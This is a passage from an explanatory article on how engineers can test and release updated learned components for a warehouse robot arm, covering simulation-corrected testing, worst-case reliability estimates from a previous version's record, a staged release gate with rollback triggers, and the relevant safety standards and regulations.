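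The first average comes from many additional simulated trials, and the second comes from the paired trials. For example, the arm's candidate might clear 92% of 2,000 simulated piles. On 60 other piles, it clears 80% in reality and 90% in the simulator. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated real success rate is 82%.

More simulated trials reduce one part of the uncertainty, but the other part depends on the 60 pairs. The method therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. If real and simulated results vary equally and have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − *ρ*) times that of the real results, so *ρ* must be above 0.5. This correlation is between individual trials, which is harder to achieve than the correlation between average success rates in the paired studies above.

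Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and 60 paired trials at a time. The results followed the correlation:

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

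The last two rows concern the same network, arm and simulator. The fourth position was harder both in reality and in simulation, so including it added a difference in difficulty that the simulator could predict. Without it, the simulated results didn't predict which objects would cause trouble, and adding more than 2,000 simulated trials didn't help.

A saving of 20% to 25% would reduce a test of 680 real trials to between 510 and 545, which is useful but modest. The engineers must also choose the real piles at random from the kind the arm will handle. If they choose neat piles because these are easier to reproduce in the simulator, the correction will be wrong for untidy ones.

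### Counting the old version's record

The active version may have made millions of picks without a serious accident. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study how much confidence such a record supports in a replacement that engineers believe to be better. They consider every probability distribution for the failure rates that fits the engineers' stated beliefs, rather than assuming one complete distribution, and report the worst result.

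Suppose engineers know that the old version fails on 0.1% of demands and are 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If they are wrong, the new version could at worst fail on every demand. Allowing for that worst case, its expected failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, so the old version's record alone is very weak evidence that the new one is reliable.

A few clean tests of the new version change this quickly. In one of the paper's examples, engineers are 99% sure that the old version's rate is at most 0.1% and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability is:

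| Clean tests of the new version | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The value can't fall below 0.1%, however many tests the new version passes. It could fall lower if the engineers had reason to think the old version might be free of faults, but nobody could argue that for a network that regularly drops packages.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against giving the new version the old one's distribution of possible failure rates and then updating it with new tests. This seemingly cautious shortcut can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse. For example, engineers might think the old version is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 10%. If they assume the same for the new version, they would expect a rate of about 0.15% after 50 tests without a failure, because a version that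 fails 10% of the time would almost never pass them all.

But the new version might have a failure rate of 2% in the cases where the old one has 10%. It is then never worse than the old version, yet its expected failure rate after 50 clean tests is about 0.63%, four times as high. A version that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 50 tests, so passing them is weaker evidence against a 2% rate than against a 10% rate.

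A longer record for the old version can increase the testing that the new version needs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, calculated this for a self-driving car that must have less than one fatal event per 100 million miles. In three of their examples, the old record helped most at between 460 and 529 million clean miles. A longer record suggested that the old version was exceptionally safe, but the stated beliefs allowed the new version to be much worse in that case, so the worst-case calculation required more new miles.

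All these results depend on the confidence that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues suggest this could be justified by, for example, adding an independent safety monitor or removing known defects. Retraining a network is a weaker reason, because it can change behaviour anywhere. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes using data from earlier versions of learned components as probably infeasible, because people can't explain the networks well enough. A shadow run in which the versions almost never disagree could provide part of the missing justification. If the new version often chooses differently, engineers should give the old version's record little weight.

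Evidence is easier to reuse when only the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions with the same software. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates for later work.

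### A gate for the warehouse arm

The following gate uses illustrative numbers for an arm that makes 14,400 picks in a 20-hour working day and drops one package in 100. The engineers submit one candidate component and write down every threshold before the tests start.

| Check | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Offline scoring | A better score than the active version, used only to choose the candidate |
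| Sandbox test | On 1,000 new piles, 95% confidence that success is no more than 2 points lower, and no new kind of rule violation |
| Shadow run | Two weeks on five arms, with no pick outside the workspace, no added delay to the active version, and no dangerous pick in a random sample of 300 disagreements |
| Limited activation | One week on three arms without a safety incident, and 95% confidence that the drop rate is no more than 0.2 points higher |

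The sandbox test only requires the candidate to perform nearly as well as the current version, because proving a small improvement would require testing too many piles. If the versions are equally good and each clears 3% of the piles that the other fails on, the candidate has about an 83% chance of meeting the 2-point requirement. The engineers examine each kind of violation but don't treat the simulated number as a forecast.

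Reviewers in the shadow run don't know which version proposed which pick. If they find no dangerous-looking picks in a sample of 300 disagreements, then at most about 1% of all disagreements contain one. Each arm produces 400 disagreements a day, so there could still be up to about four such picks per arm every day. The first real use therefore needs strict physical limits.

The candidate therefore starts on three arms at different sites. These arms run at half speed and handle only boxes under 2 kilograms, with nobody inside the safety fence. An operator is on duty, and the active version is ready to take over. Three other arms run the active version under the same limits for comparison. The candidate makes about 150,000 picks in a week.

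Some events trigger a rollback at once, such as a movement outside the workspace, a collision with the fence, or a command that arrives after the maximum delay. A single drop does not, because the active version drops packages too. The engineers instead count drops in blocks of 1,000 picks on each arm, and they expect ten per block. Over the 150 blocks in a week, a trigger at 20 drops would give a candidate as good as the active version about a 41% chance of a false rollback. At 25 drops, that chance is under 1%. If the candidate's drop rate rises to 3%, this trigger has an 84% chance of firing within the first block, which takes about 2.8 working hours at the half-speed rate of 360 picks an hour. If the drop rate rises to 2%, the trigger has an 82% chance of firing within ten blocks.

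These calculations treat drops as independent, but one batch of slippery bags could cause 25 in an hour. The arms running the active version can help identify such a batch if they receive the same packages. The engineers should still roll back before investigating.

The gate also needs outcomes besides activation and rejection. *RoboLineage* has four: deploy, hold, roll back, or collect more data. Collecting more data would suit a candidate that performs well but encountered only 12 transparent bags during the shadow run. If the engineers use a candidate's failures to train the next one, they need new piles for the next sandbox test.

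This gate allows activation while some uncertainty remains and compensates with close monitoring. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes a similar approach for self-driving cars, which will probably enter service before there is enough data for high confidence in their safety. It would accept less confidence at deployment in return for stricter feedback from the field, but only with a practicable amount of testing, sound engineering and a strong safety culture. This approach suits a fenced robot arm better than a car among pedestrians, because the arm's first mistakes are likely to damage packages rather than injure people.

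### What written rules require

The main written rules require proof of safety but not a shadow run. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates for road vehicles, doesn't mention shadow operation. It requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. Before an update, they must identify the vehicles and functions it affects, assess its effect on safety and type approval, and confirm that it has passed verification and validation. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This is narrower than the arm's rollback, which also covers updates that install correctly but perform badly.

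UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Developers must keep the argument valid when the product changes. The standard encourages evidence from operation, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, but leaves the choice of tests largely to the developers. ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction, for example when a detector misinterprets an unusual scene. It calls for developers to look for both known and unknown dangerous scenarios and to keep watching for them after release. A shadow run can contribute evidence under either standard.

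Salako and colleagues explain that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a service record as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. A retrained network would therefore have to build a new record from scratch. They consider this too strict because a small change makes the old evidence less relevant but rarely worthless.

A United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. It also requires the manufacturer to provide evidence of safety without prescribing a particular release sequence.

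For the warehouse arm, the most relevant of these laws is the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from a machine's intended changes in behaviour. Someone who makes an unplanned digital change may take on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment, if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk and the machine then needs new protective measures. The machine must also record each version of safety software uploaded to it and keep that record for five years after the upload. The regulation doesn't mention shadow runs. Its procedures are stricter for learned components that perform a safety function, such as detecting a person near the arm, than for a network that only chooses which package to lift.
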